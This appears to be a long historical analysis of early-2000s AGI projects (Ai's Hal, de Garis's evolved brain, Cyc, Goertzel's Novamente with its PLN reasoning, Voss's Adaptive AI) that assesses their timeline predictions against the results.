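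One of her explanations shows how easily a sympathetic reader could see a child in the transcript. When Hal was asked to say "book" and answered "block", Treister-Goren attributed the mistake to the words' similar sounds, which small children confuse. But Hal worked only with typed characters and had never heard or made a sound. Treister-Goren was not a detached judge. She told the BBC that she had tried to call Hal "it" but found this harder as their communication deepened (Chen, 2001, *Computer babbles like a baby*).

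A bigger difficulty was the step from 18 months to adulthood. Children move up the scale together because their brains develop in roughly the same way, and there was no reason to expect a program to follow them. Hal had reached the level of an 18-month-old by September 2001, when it was just over a year old, but that pace could not be assumed to continue, even though it would have made ten years a generous estimate. Treister-Goren and Hutchens had noticed that a conversational program might produce sentences as complex as a five-year-old's while using pronouns like a nine-month-old. They did not explain how they arrived at ten years, or why learning methods that could produce "daddy work bye bye" would later produce an argument or a joke.

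Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, put the project's probability of passing the Turing test in ten years "at zero" unless the company changed its theory (Yudkowsky 2001, *Re: Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult*). He guessed that Hal's babble was as dumb as it looked, and not a simple version of something that could grow. He admitted that he was judging from fragments because the company kept its methods secret. Goertzel criticized Ai for having a very small team and for relying on statistics about language instead of deep cognition and meaning.

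Yudkowsky's forecast has held up better than Goertzel's objection. Large language models now converse fluently, and they also learn largely by predicting the next piece of text, though with vastly more text and computing power than Hal had. Hal's principle was promising, but the date projected for it was wrong by many years.

The wider state of the art did not support the schedule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, fairly unsubtle questions could easily expose the programs entered in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test, at the end of the twentieth century. Treister-Goren and Hutchens agreed that the contest had contributed nothing to artificial intelligence. They blamed its entrants' hand-written rules and tricks, and saw the failure of other methods as a reason to try their own.

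In 2001 Dunietz told the BBC that by 2010 computers like Hal would talk naturally with people and manage switchboards and schedules. On its web page, as copied in June 2004, the company still promised to pass the Turing test "within the next 10 years". If the company wrote that in 2004, the target had moved to 2014, but it may have left an old page unchanged.

Hutchens left in 2001, the year the paper appeared. The blog post *megahal jason hutchens and ai ltd nv* (2010) describes a visit to the company's website in the year by which Dunietz had expected natural conversation. The blogger found a chatbot that seemed more advanced than the infant Hal but not very different from Eliza, a simple conversation program from the 1960s. The blogger found nothing about how the child machine's education had gone.

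### De Garis's artificial brain

Hugo de Garis, an Australian who had moved from physics to artificial intelligence, was less independent than Goertzel or Voss. From 1993 to February 2000 he headed the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. The machine central to his project came from Genobyte, a company in Boulder, Colorado, that the engineer Michael Korkin founded in 1997.

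De Garis did not think anyone could design a brain by hand, so he tried to evolve one in pieces. De Garis and Korkin (2001) explain in *An artificial brain* that his early experiments had produced small networks of simulated brain cells that could make a pair of stick legs walk. He wanted to join many of these networks, which he called modules, but an early-1990s Macintosh became too slow after about a dozen. In 1992 he learned of chips whose circuits a user could rewire by loading a new string of ones and zeros. If the string could change at random, the chip could evolve circuits at electronic speed.

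Korkin's machine used 72 of these chips. Each module grew inside a cube of about 14,000 cells. A string of bits determined where the neurons were and how their branches spread from cell to cell. The designer specified the signal the module should produce. The machine grew about 100 different modules, scored each by how closely its output matched the target, discarded the worst, and copied the best with small random changes. It repeated this for several hundred generations, which took about a second in total, and stored the best module in memory. The memory had room for 64,000 modules, containing about 75 million neurons altogether.

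Genobyte completed the machine in 1999, and research with it began that December. The hardware promise was largely kept, but the neuron count fell far short of de Garis's goal. He had set out in 1993 to build a billion neurons by 2001. Broderick (1997), in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, recorded that in December 1997 de Garis still gave that target on his website and said he expected to meet it "on time", with 10 million neurons already built. When he took delivery of the machine, a seminar notice from the Krasnow Institute at George Mason University gave its capacity as 40 million neurons. The later figure of 75 million was less than a thirteenth of the original goal.

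De Garis and Korkin chose a robot kitten to silence critics who thought an artificial brain was absurd. They planned to give it 23 motors and hundreds of behaviours. It would exchange radio signals with the brain, which was far too big to fit inside it. They expected it to be running around the laboratory "in about 2 years", behaving so much like a kitten that a casual observer would see that a brain was controlling it.

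Their schedule was unusually explicit, and its weak point was that people had to decide what each part of a kitten's mind should do. They assumed that a person would need 30 minutes to think of each module's function and a way to score it. For 64,000 modules that comes to 32,000 hours, so they asked for 16 designers for two years. At one second per module, the machine could in principle evolve the whole brain in under 18 hours, so almost all of the remaining work was human.

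Nobody had any experience from which to estimate this, and the problem of building a brain of 64,000 modules had not yet been formulated. De Garis and Korkin planned to begin with single modules and only later connect tens, hundreds and thousands of them. The half hour did not include working out how the modules should fit together, or replacing those that failed to evolve. De Garis and Korkin had also found that a module could follow a complicated target signal for only a limited time, so a longer behaviour would need several modules working in turn.

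De Garis's most direct promise about human intelligence was also based on neuron counts. *AI*, a mailing-list post (Colvin, 2000), reproduced an article from the Melbourne newspaper The Age that gave his dates for three generations of brain. The first would be finished in 2001. The second, in about 2007, would have more than 10 billion neurons. Given the 23 billion neurons in a man's cortex, the newspaper put this at about the level of a village idiot. The third, in about 2011, would have 1,000 billion neurons.

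The comparison assumes that an artificial neuron can do about as much as a real one, and that enough of them together will be intelligent. De Garis's neurons exchanged one-bit signals and fired when a small counter passed a threshold, usually two. He and Korkin had deliberately simplified them to fit on the chips, accepting that this would limit what the circuits could learn. Even if the neurons had been as good as real ones, someone would still have had to specify what each module was for. De Garis and Korkin calculated that a second-generation brain of a million modules would need about 250 designers.

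De Garis was more cautious about the distant future, placing godlike machines, which he called artilects, 50 to 100 years away. He feared a war over whether to build them. The press covered both his near-term and long-term predictions, but others could soon check only the near-term ones.

The results fell far short of a kitten's abilities. According to Fandom's *Hugo de Garis*, the evolved circuits could distinguish horizontal lines from random noise, or tell apart two regular signals with different periods. The project never produced a working controller for the robot, and in February 2001 ATR closed the laboratory running it, which ended the project. By then de Garis had moved to Starlab, a research company in Brussels, to continue the work, and he held adjunct posts at Utah State University and at Wuhan University in China. He later directed an artificial brains laboratory at Xiamen University,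 also in China, and retired in 2010, according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG).

In 2001, Goertzel found the work fascinating and thought the machine might serve as a component of Webmind, but he saw it as a hardware platform without a clear idea of how to make it intelligent. He compared it with the Connection Machine, whose makers had also built impressive hardware without an equally detailed design for a mind. Artificial Development, a company that planned a large cortex simulation called CCortex, likewise emphasised the number of neurons. No reliable source has been found showing that the company promised human-level intelligence by a specific date.

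### Collecting what people know

Other builders thought knowledge was what AI lacked. Chris McKinstry's Mindpixel, which began in 2000, asked volunteers on the Web for short statements that people could mark true or false. The project directly produced a body of data, and a target for collecting data is not a prediction of when a machine will think. Mindpixel also lacks a well-documented promise of human-level intelligence by a particular date, so it cannot show whether McKinstry shared Goertzel's optimism about timing.

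Cyc, an older and much larger attempt, is a useful comparison because it had been funded since 1984 and had an unusually concrete task. Goertzel described its aim as entering everything a ten-year-old knows. Each fact was a separate job, and the staff could count the facts they had entered.

According to Goertzel, Cyc had a very large database after 17 years, a fairly ordinary program for drawing conclusions from it, and a few obscure products, with more on the way, but no thinking program. He admitted that he did not know how Cyc had stayed funded. Two decades later, Lex Fridman introduced his interview with Cyc's founder, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, by saying that many of the project's core ideas would likely form part of a future superintelligent system.

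If Fridman is right, Cyc was building a necessary part, but its history still weakens the claim that a builder with a plan mainly needs time and money. Goertzel could reasonably object that Cyc had the wrong plan, since it relied on knowledge entered by hand, while Webmind was supposed to learn. But that objection does not support the estimate, because the people who started Cyc also thought they had the right plan, and they needed years of work to find out what it would produce.

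Even Cyc's list of facts was hard to define, because children cannot write out everything they know, and much of it is so obvious that nobody thinks to mention it. No one knew how many facts were still missing, or whether a program that had them all would be able to think.

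## April 2001 to 2009: Novamente and the promise to finish with modest funding

When Webmind failed in the spring of 2001, Goertzel estimated that finishing its thinking machine would take $2 million and one to two years, according to Wired. In his technical article that April, he estimated 18 to 24 months from the arrival of new funding.

The $2 million was less than a tenth of what Webmind had raised. At that company's average rate of funding, it would have lasted under four months, but a small team in Brazil could make it last much longer. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, a June 2001 email to possible investors, Goertzel (2001) estimated that $100,000 would pay six Brazilian engineers for six months. At those wages, $2 million would employ 30 engineers for two years if the company spent nothing on computers or offices. That was a reasonable price for a large programming job, but it was reasonable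 for a thinking machine only if little besides programming remained to be done.

### What the first version was to do

Goertzel promised a program that would know who and what it was, hold intelligent conversations and keep learning from experience. Version 1.0 was to converse in simple English, learn its users' preferences and make economic predictions. It was to exchange ideas with other copies of the AI Engine in KNOW, a formal language the team had invented. It was also to write up its discoveries, report on its own state and adjust its settings.

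He also wanted most intelligent people, including computer scientists, to see the program as intelligent and self-aware. This is the closest thing to a test in the article, since someone could have let computer scientists talk to the program and counted how many agreed.

Goertzel thought that a later version might compete with people overall within a couple of years of the first release, and that the team could enable the program to rewrite its own source code in about the same time. He expected a version dramatically smarter than any human a few years after that. If the money had arrived in mid-2001, the first version would have been due in the first half of 2003, and the one that might compete with people in about 2005. He expected the first "moderately intelligent conversations" in 2002 if new funding came before the team dispersed.

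The article also contains reasons to doubt the price. Goertzel acknowledged that two tasks seemed to need vastly more computing power than a few dozen good personal computers could provide. One was learning new procedures, which he hoped to run in the background on up to millions of machines across the internet. The other was real-time conversation, for which he suggested a supercomputer. Conversation was his first goal for version 1.0, and a supercomputer would have been hard to afford on $2 million.

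Goertzel left another difficulty for version 2.0. A program that improves its own code has to reason about mathematics and software, and it needs a way to choose which reasoning steps to take. He thought the team could teach it to choose through a series of graded problems, much as people learn. Choosing these steps, known as inference control, troubled the project long before any program was ready to rewrite itself.

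### A business to pay for the research

Goertzel did not receive large donations, and he decided that the most likely way to pay for real AI was to sell something else first. About a dozen former Webmind staff joined him in a venture called Cognitive Bioscience, which would use their technology to analyse data on genes and proteins. He sought $1 million, expected a profit within about a year of receiving it, and projected revenues of $20 million to $80 million or more for 2003. He planned to spend the profits on increasingly ambitious AI research.

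He told investors that Webmind's worst technical mistake had been to build on a Java framework that never ran fast enough. The new team was rewriting the design in C, and three people had finished about a third of it in two months. At that pace, the rest would take four more months.

A bioinformatics company did follow. According to his résumé, Goertzel ran Biomind from 2002 to 2011, raised more than $400,000 for it from private investors, and sold its software to the US National Institutes of Health and Centers for Disease Control. Its staff of seven programmers and biologists and one salesperson was very small for a company on the scale he had projected.

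The AGI work continued at a sister company, Novamente, which supported itself by consulting. Goertzel's résumé lists more than 20 contracts, including work on text search for US Army intelligence, the extraction of facts from biomedical papers, and financial prediction. The only grant it lists for AGI research in the company's first six years is $100,000 from the Jeffrey Epstein Foundation in 2001. In *Ben Goertzel* (2007), an October interview with Nason for the website Machines Like Us, Goertzel said that "an unholy variety" of consulting jobs had paid the bills through 2006.

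Commercial work could pull the research in the wrong direction. In a mailing-list post, *Ben vs. the AI academics*, Goertzel (2004) described a commercial project that needed software to process language. A member of the team spent a year building a module with hand-written rules, although the whole point of Novamente was that it should learn. Goertzel planned to replace the module in 2005 with one that learned. He thought the pressure for useful results kept a team from going far in a useless direction, but could also slow the team down tremendously.

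In a talk published in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) said that the customers wanted fairly simple tools for finding patterns or analysing language, and that none had offered to pay for a system that could understand itself. He said Novamente had been a spare-time project since 2001 and only recently had three people working on it full time.

Nobody funded a full-time team, so the absence of a first version in 2003 does not refute Goertzel's estimate. But the team kept working on a small budget, and its progress is evidence about how much remained to be done.

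### A simpler design

Goertzel still believed in Webmind's basic approach, but by 2004 he thought its theory had been too complicated and had led to software too large to maintain and tune. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had recently advised researchers to make their theories of mind as complex as possible, for fear of leaving something out. With Novamente, Goertzel tried to do the opposite and find the simplest design from which all the abilities of a mind could emerge.

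Goertzel's *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, an undated paper from about the time of the 2007 talk, gives the fullest short account of Novamente. The system stored its knowledge in a network of nodes and links, which the team called Atoms. A node might represent a cat, a particular table, or something the system had just seen, but most nodes stood for things with no convenient English name. A link might record that cats are animals, or that two items had often been useful together.

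Each Atom carried two kinds of numbers. Its truth value recorded how probable a statement was and how much evidence supported it, so the system could distinguish a guess from a well-tested belief with the same probability. Its attention value recorded how important the Atom was at the moment and was likely to be in the long run.

Several processes worked on this shared network:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) drew uncertain conclusions from uncertain knowledge.
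- MOSES, which Moshe Looks developed in a doctoral thesis at Washington University, evolved small computer programs. It combined the usual variation and selection with statistical models of what the better programs had in common.
- A pattern miner searched the network for combinations that were frequent or surprising.
- A simulated economy distributed attention, with one currency for short-term importance and another for long-term importance.

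Novamente was also meant to learn from patterns in its own activity. In his 2007 talk, Goertzel gave the example of nodes for "cat", "mouse", "tail" and "furry". If the system kept using them together, it would create a new node for cat-related things, which it could then reason about. He thought a self might form in much the same way, when a system recognised patterns in its own behaviour and used them as a model of itself.

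Novamente was therefore an integrative design, like Webmind. Goertzel thought projects that connected the best components from several research teams were unlikely to succeed. He believed the designer had to plan each part in detail for its effect on the whole.

### One step of reasoning

Outsiders can examine PLN more closely than any other part of Novamente because the team published a book about it. Jeff Pressing, who had worked on Webmind's analysis of numbers, helped start PLN before he died in 2002. It grew partly out of NARS, the reasoning system that Pei Wang had brought to Webmind. Goertzel (2024) recalls in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities* that PLN was originally meant to behave like NARS when evidence was scarce and more like ordinary statistics when it was plentiful.

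PLN's most basic rule is deduction. If the system knows how many As are Bs and how many Bs are Cs, it can estimate how many As are Cs. Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, give this formula:

s(AC) = s(AB) × s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

Here s(AB) is the proportion of As that are Bs, and s(B) is the proportion of all things under consideration that are Bs.

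Suppose a system has to estimate what share of the animals at a harbour can fly. In its data, 80% of the harbour animals are birds and 90% of birds can fly. Of all the animals in the data, 20% are birds and 30% can fly. So s(AB) = 0.8, s(BC) = 0.9, s(B) = 0.2 and s(C) = 0.3.

The first part of the formula covers harbour animals that are birds. If harbour birds fly as often as other birds, flying birds make up 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the harbour animals.

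The rest of the formula covers the remaining 20%, which are not birds. Flying birds make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all animals. Since 0.30 of all animals fly, the other 0.12 must be other fliers, such as bats. Non-birds make up 0.8 of all animals, so 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.15 of them fly. Applying that rate to the harbour's non-birds gives 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. The estimate is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, so about three quarters of the harbour animals can fly.

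This is an estimate because the premises do not determine the answer. Goertzel and colleagues show this with a case in which half of A lies in B and half of B lies in C. A and C might then be identical or have nothing in common. The formula gives the average over all possibilities consistent with the premises. It assumes that birds at the harbour are as likely to be able to fly as other birds.

That assumption can be badly wrong. All penguins are birds, and if 90% of birds fly, the formula implies that 90% of penguins do. Goertzel later called the assumption crude, though he pointed out that other probabilistic methods make similar ones. The team also developed an alternative formula, which treats concepts as round regions in a space of features. It gives 0.72 for the harbour, so the choice of formula hardly matters there.

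PLN could also track how uncertain a conclusion was. For instance, it might record a 90% chance that its estimate would lie between 0.8 and 0.9 after ten more observations. In one example from the book, the system combines a premise in that range with another between 0.7 and 0.8, and its conclusion falls between about 0.62 and 0.74. That single step widens the range from 0.10 to almost 0.13. A long chain of sound steps can therefore end in a conclusion too vague to use.

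### Choosing the steps

Rules like deduction determine what follows from a set of premises, but the system still has to choose those premises and decide which rule to apply next. Goertzel and colleagues described making these choices as, in a sense, "the most difficult aspect of inference".

The difficulty is that the number of possible chains multiplies with each step. A system with 100 options at each of four steps has 100 million possible chains. A computer that checked a million chains per second could try them all in less than two minutes. With six steps it would need more than 11 days, and with eight steps more than 300 years. A system with as much knowledge as a person has far more than 100 options at each step. Faster hardware helps only a little, because even with 100 options per step, a machine 100 times as fast can search only one step further in the same time.

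Uncertainty makes the problem worse. A theorem prover for ordinary logic can stop once it finds a valid proof, but PLN's first path to a conclusion might yield only a low-confidence estimate. The system therefore had to look for other paths, combine their results or choose between them, and determine when further searching was no longer worthwhile.

The team treated the choice like that of a gambler dividing coins between slot machines that have paid well and others that might pay better. PLN gave each possible step a score, such as the amount of evidence it had yielded divided by the effort it had taken. It then chose a step at random, but favoured those with higher scores. Lowering a setting called the temperature made this preference stronger. If two steps had scores of 2 and 1, PLN would choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 98% of the time at 0.25.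 Among steps it had not tried, it favoured narrow questions over broad ones, and looking up a fact over guessing.

Control could also prevent some mistakes. A system with information about penguins should use it before reasoning from birds in general. PLN had no rule requiring this, so the team proposed that the system consult the nearest category first and broader ones later.

Goertzel and colleagues acknowledged that their methods coped adequately only with "fairly simple inferences" and that PLN would need a more thorough solution to be useful for powerful general intelligence. They expected the rest of Novamente to provide one.

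Goertzel told Nason that PLN, MOSES and the attention system could each produce a thinking machine in principle, but that each alone would need impossible amounts of computing power as problems grew harder. Together, they would pass parts of a problem to one another. For example, MOSES would help PLN discard unpromising branches of its search, and background knowledge would guide the evolution of programs. He claimed that this avoided the explosive growth in computing power for all but very large and complex problems.

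The idea is sensible. People do not consider every possible chain of thought, so they must have some way of ignoring most of them. If the attention system could reduce 100 options to the best three at each step, four steps would leave only 81 chains to check.

However, the shortlist also has to contain the right step. If it does so 90% of the time, a correct four-step chain has about a 66% chance of surviving. For a 20-step chain the chance is about 12%, and there are still almost 3.5 billion chains to search. The plan therefore depended on how good each component's advice would be, which nobody could calculate from the design. The team had to build the components, connect them and measure the result, and it had not yet done so when Goertzel told Nason that "we got the AGI design right".

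### Lessons for an artificial infant

The team intended to educate Novamente in much the same way as Baby Webmind, but in a world of objects instead of files. The team was already building this world, called AGISim, in 2004. It was a three-dimensional simulation based on free software for video games. The AI controlled one humanoid figure, and a human teacher controlled another. They could talk through a chat window, and the AI could walk around and pick things up. A simulation was cheaper than a robot and easier to share between programmers in different countries.

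Goertzel based his curriculum on the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory that children's thinking develops in stages. Goertzel's version starts with an infantile stage, followed by a concrete stage with a richer set of mental operations, and then a formal stage of abstract reasoning and hypotheses. He added a reflective stage, in which the system would understand itself well enough to modify its own mind. He wanted Novamente to master each stage before attempting the next.

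By early 2007 the system was still in the infantile stage. The team had taught the simulated figure to play fetch and tag, find objects, and recognise some of them by name. They were also hiding objects to see whether the AI remembered that the objects still existed, one of Piaget's tests for babies. Goertzel admitted that the software had bugs, that the figure walked awkwardly, and that the team had not yet done much with language learning.

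These were real results, but for only part of the design. The system that learned the simple tasks lacked some of the planned processes, so it could not show whether the complete set would keep the number of options manageable. In *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, Goertzel addressed that question with a thought experiment about how a finished Novamente ought to behave in a repeated egg hunt, a game that involves seeing, moving, dealing with other players and having some idea of oneself. He labelled this part of the paper speculative and said the game's more advanced social aspects were beyond the software at the time.

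Goertzel ultimately wanted an artificial scientist that would read data from the internet and make discoveries with human colleagues. Behind the whole curriculum was his hypothesis that science requires no mental machinery beyond what a good egg hunter needs. If so, a system that had mastered the nursery tasks would mostly need more teaching to become a scientist, and a project at the infantile stage could be only a few years from its goal.

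Human children are some evidence for this, since they can go from hunting eggs to doing science without anyone redesigning their brains. But Goertzel's hypothesis concerned a player that hunted eggs in a "robust, adaptive, socially and reflectively aware" way, and programmers can write egg-hunting software that has none of these qualities. Success at fetch or tag was therefore weak evidence that Novamente was on the way to doing science, unless the team could show that the system had learned these games in a way that would carry over to harder tasks.

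In early 2007 the company stopped taking every kind of consulting work and concentrated on characters for virtual worlds. Goertzel thought this suited both the business and the research, because customers would pay for the characters and potentially millions of players would teach them. He compared the players' teaching to the way Google had become useful by drawing on the judgment of everyone who put links on a web page.

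The characters Novamente built were pets. It made virtual dogs for the Electric Sheep Company, which worked in online worlds, and developed PetBrain, software that was due to appear in a children's game in April 2010. A virtual dog was a shrewd product because nobody expects a dog to hold a conversation. For the same reason, a popular one would have shown little about progress towards human-level intelligence. Goertzel's résumé lists the customer and the planned launch but includes no measure of what the pets learned.

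### "Maybe 40 percent complete"

In the 2007 talk, Goertzel estimated that the team had implemented "maybe 40 percent" of Novamente. In April 2001 he had called Webmind three quarters finished, and in June 2001 he had put the rewrite in C at about a third. The three figures describe different software, so they do not show that the work was going backwards. But part of the team's earlier progress no longer counted each time it adopted a new architecture, so the earlier fractions were poor guides to how soon a finished system would appear.

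If the team had taken six years to complete 40%, the remaining 60% would take another nine at the same average pace, until about 2016. Three full-time programmers could expect to go faster than people working in their spare time. But the last parts of a design are often the hardest, and Goertzel wrote in *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* that progress was slow partly because the team had to define and test many details that the overall design did not fully specify. An estimate based on the number of components left to code would omit the work of deciding what some of them should do.

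Goertzel's next milestone was a fully functional artificial infant in the simulated world. Goertzel (2007) estimated that it would take seven to ten person-years of programming and testing, and put it about one year away with "a bit more funding". Finishing in one year would have required seven to ten people on the job, and the company had three. At the Brazilian wages he had quoted in 2001, the work would have cost about $230,000 to $330,000.

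This was Goertzel's most useful estimate, because it specified a limited goal, an amount of work and a short period. It also called for only a few hundred thousand dollars. Biomind alone raised more than that from private investors over its lifetime, although for a different purpose. If that sum really would have produced an artificial infant, the failure to raise it was a great misfortune. But investors had reason to be wary, because Goertzel had told them in 2001 that the rewrite in C was going fast, and six years later he still had no finished system.

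Goertzel thought that Novamente could reach AGI itself in five years if it got enough funding and "everything went right". This was a best case, since large software projects seldom go entirely right. In the same talk he acknowledged that predicting what will happen is much easier than predicting when, and that even Microsoft could not tell how long its next version of Windows would take. The timing of AGI was harder to predict than that of Windows, because nobody had built an AGI before.

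For the field as a whole, he suggested 2020, a date he called "not quite out of a hat". He expected imitating the human brain to take until about 2040, because scientists understood so little of its higher functions. He acknowledged that his own route was riskier, since the designers might not be clever enough and their designs might fail. But it did not depend on advances in neuroscience, and he described the remaining work as a series of concrete and well-charted steps.

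### Ten years, with a proviso

Goertzel also predicted the Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people would advance technology faster than people could follow. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The ten-year prediction applied only if "we", meaning roughly the people interested in AGI, really tried.

Goertzel's estimate of the time remaining then shrank as the years passed. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes a later talk by him, "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try". In October 2007 he told Nason that a Singularity by about 2015 was "not an absurdity", and that 2020 should be achievable with a concerted effort. In 2008 he gave three to ten years for human-level AGI, an estimate that the AGI researcher Richard Loosemore disputed. Goertzel said at the 2009 Singularity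 Summit that he now had just seven years left, according to a live report by The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society.

| Date of statement | What Goertzel expected | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | First version of the AI Engine | Within 18 to 24 months | Funding |
| April 2001 | A version competitive with people | A couple of years after the first version | Funding |
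| Early 2007 | Artificial infant | About 2008 | A bit more funding |
| Early 2007 | AGI from Novamente | About 2012 | Enough funding, and everything going right |
| 2006 and 2009 | Positive Singularity | 2016 | Really trying |
| October 2007 | Singularity | Perhaps 2015, more safely 2020 | A concerted effort |

Goertzel's estimates of ten years in 2006 and seven years in 2009 both pointed to 2016, although he also mentioned 2015 and 2020 in between. But the promise was conditional on serious effort, so the estimate should have fallen from ten years to seven only if three years of that effort had taken place.

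Goertzel did not behave as though they had, since he ended his 2009 talk by saying that the project needed money and programmers who knew C++, much as he had in 2001. He had gained some help by then, having released part of Novamente's technology in 2008 as OpenCog, a project open to volunteers. One could argue that the world as a whole was trying harder and that better computers were bringing the date closer whatever happened to his company, but then the prediction was no longer about what a small team could do with modest funding.

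The New Atlantis's reporter was unimpressed by the evidence of progress in the talk. Goertzel demonstrated the ambiguity of language with a scene in the virtual world Second Life, where two female avatars controlled by Brazilian programmers played with a dog. The reporter thought this problem oddly elementary for so grand a subject, because AI researchers had worked on it since the field began. Goertzel also described programs that had found important results in scientific data. The reporter granted that the results were interesting, but noted that such practical successes had led the field away from general intelligence decades earlier.

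The proviso also made the prediction very hard to test. In 2001 and early 2007, Goertzel had said how long the work would take and how much money or labour it would need, so an investor could have supplied that and checked the results. He gave no budget or number of people for "really trying", so there was no agreed way to tell whether the ten years had started.

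## 2001 to 2013: Adaptive AI and its estimate of three to six years

On 10 December 2005, Peter Voss told a legal colloquium in Florida that his company, Adaptive AI, expected to reach AGI in three to six years, which meant between December 2008 and December 2011. He did not make the estimate conditional on money or effort.

In *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, a mailing-list message of 10 December 2001, Voss (2001) announced a new firm that would develop and sell a general intelligence engine, "probably also the first". He was looking for investors and for programmers, including trainees. The programmers did not need experience in AI, he wrote, because the project covered totally new territory. This fitted his belief that most people in the field started from mistaken ideas. Two weeks later, in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, Voss (2001) invited possible staff and investors to one-day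 sessions in San Diego, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, where he would present his model of intelligence and his business plan.

### A small set of functions

Voss gave the fullest account of the design in a chapter he put online in August 2002. He thought general intelligence needed only a few basic abilities, provided they worked closely together. A system had to remember and recognise patterns, relate them to each other, learn and perform actions, judge feedback against its goals, and adjust its own settings.

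The software had three parts. Components called probes acted as its senses and limbs. A central store held everything it learned, and a control program ran the cycle of sensing, learning and acting.

The probes turned what they sensed into lists of numbers, one for each feature. Suppose a probe rates objects from 0 to 10 for size and for redness, and the system has stored a red ball as (3, 9) with a tolerance of 1 on each number. An object at (3.4, 8.7) is within the tolerance, so the system treats it as the same kind of thing and merges the two records, a step Voss called "nudging". An object at (8, 9) is too big to match and gets its own record. The real system used many more features, varied the tolerances as it learned, and deleted patterns that turned out not to matter.

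Links joined patterns that had occurred together, one after another, or near each other in space. When the system recognised one pattern, the links made related ones easier to recognise, which helped it interpret ambiguous input. It learned actions from a teacher or by random exploration, tied them to what it perceived, and strengthened or weakened those ties according to the results.

One probe let the system monitor and change its own settings. Voss wanted the software to do most of the tuning that Webmind's engineers had done by hand.

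Voss's design was also more uniform than Goertzel's. He wanted a single network to learn all its knowledge and skills from experience, whereas Webmind and Novamente joined separate components. In a part of the chapter that they wrote together, Voss and Shane Legg criticised Novamente for relying on reasoning methods that its designers had coded in advance. They argued that such a system might manipulate symbols whose meaning it had never learned from the world, and might break when circumstances changed. As editors of *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin credited Voss with combining learning methods that others had used only in isolation, in an effort to make a whole mind.

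### Animals before language

Voss planned to reach roughly the level of an animal first and leave language, abstract thought and formal logic until later. He wrote that work on language, logic or robotics at this stage was "a costly sideshow". He also gave the system very limited senses and movement. He saw no need to build a capable body, because Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking had shown that people can be highly intelligent without sight and hearing, or with almost no movement.

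He supported this order of work with evidence from genetics, evolution and child development. Humans differ only modestly from other higher animals, and the differences arose quickly by evolutionary standards. He concluded that a system that could learn as flexibly as an ape or a young child would need only modest structural changes to reach human intelligence.

This argument is a reasonable case for starting with animals, but a poor reason to expect to finish soon. If the step from ape to human is small, most of the difficulty lies in reaching the ape's level, and Voss wrote that his near-term work "barely approaches higher-level animal cognition". He thought it surpassed animals in some respects but fell far short in others, such as coordinating senses and movement. A small biological change may also be hard for an engineer to find, because evolution modified whole populations of working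 apes, while Voss had a prototype on a desktop computer.

### What the tests measured

The prototype ran on one ordinary PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. In 2002 Voss reported that it could process several complex patterns per second while drawing on well over a million stored features. The revised chapter in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Springer, copyright 2007) lowered the number of features to hundreds of thousands. He did not explain the change. The patterns may have become more complex, or he may have corrected an earlier figure, but the prototype had apparently not grown between the two versions.

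Voss proposed three tests, all set in simple two-dimensional simulated worlds:

- As a security monitor, the system would watch a factory or office. It had to learn the normal scene by looking at it, learn minor disturbances from a few examples, and treat anything else as a serious alarm. It also had to learn to look more closely when something seemed wrong.
- As a sight assistant, it would steer a movable eye by voice command and name at least a hundred objects. A trainer would teach it the names and the commands.
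- As a maze explorer, it would find its way around a world of fixed and moving objects, learning which ones helped and which ones harmed it. The trainer could also teach it something like a dog's tricks.

Voss wrote that other programs had done such tasks many times, and that the important difference was that his system would do them without task-specific programming. That is a sensible thing to measure. A single program that learned to guard a building, name objects and explore a maze would have more internal intelligence, in Voss's sense, than three programs that each did one of these jobs better.

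The 2002 chapter, however, gives no scores, error rates or comparisons with other learning programs, so a reader cannot tell how well the prototype did or how much training it needed. The company built both the prototype and the simulated worlds it was tested in. People chose which features the prototype's probes would detect, and they could write some of its behaviour in advance with a configuration script. If those features made the objects easy to tell apart, part of the prototype's apparent intelligence would have come from the people who chose them.

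None of the tests involved reasoning or real conversation. They also didn't require the system to use what it had learned in one task to learn another faster, although Voss expected this kind of learning to carry it towards human intelligence. He acknowledged that the field had no agreed tests for low-level general intelligence and expected to develop better measures as the project progressed.

By the time of the revised chapter, the team had begun testing the basic components together, which Voss called a key milestone. Scripts ran most of the tests in the simulated worlds, and the staff experimented by hand in other settings. Voss listed five stages of development and said the team had reached the last, an "increased level of functionality". The first four stages ended with a system of integrated low-level abilities. The fifth had no stated end, so it could include almost all the development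 between an artificial animal and a human mind.

### From equity to a search for thirty engineers

In December 2002, a year after the company was founded, Voss (2002) advertised for one or two full-time people in Los Angeles to design, run and analyse training and testing tasks. His notice, *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, offered pay mainly in "equity and satisfaction", with a little cash. Such terms attract people who believe in a project. The notice also suggests that the company was small and had little money.

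In April 2005 the company was looking for a chief technical officer. *Job* (Dienes, 2005) described a much larger undertaking, in which the new officer would hire and manage up to 20 to 30 engineers and scientists. After more than three years on a proof of concept, the company had moved from research to full-scale development and had begun a multi-year plan to build a commercial engine. Products would run on the engine, but the company would not design it for any particular product.

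The Lifeboat Foundation's biography of Justin Corwin, an Adaptive AI employee, gives the same date for the change and describes the new phase as "geared towards commercialization". Corwin was a programmer and "AI psychologist" who worked mainly on the system's behavior.

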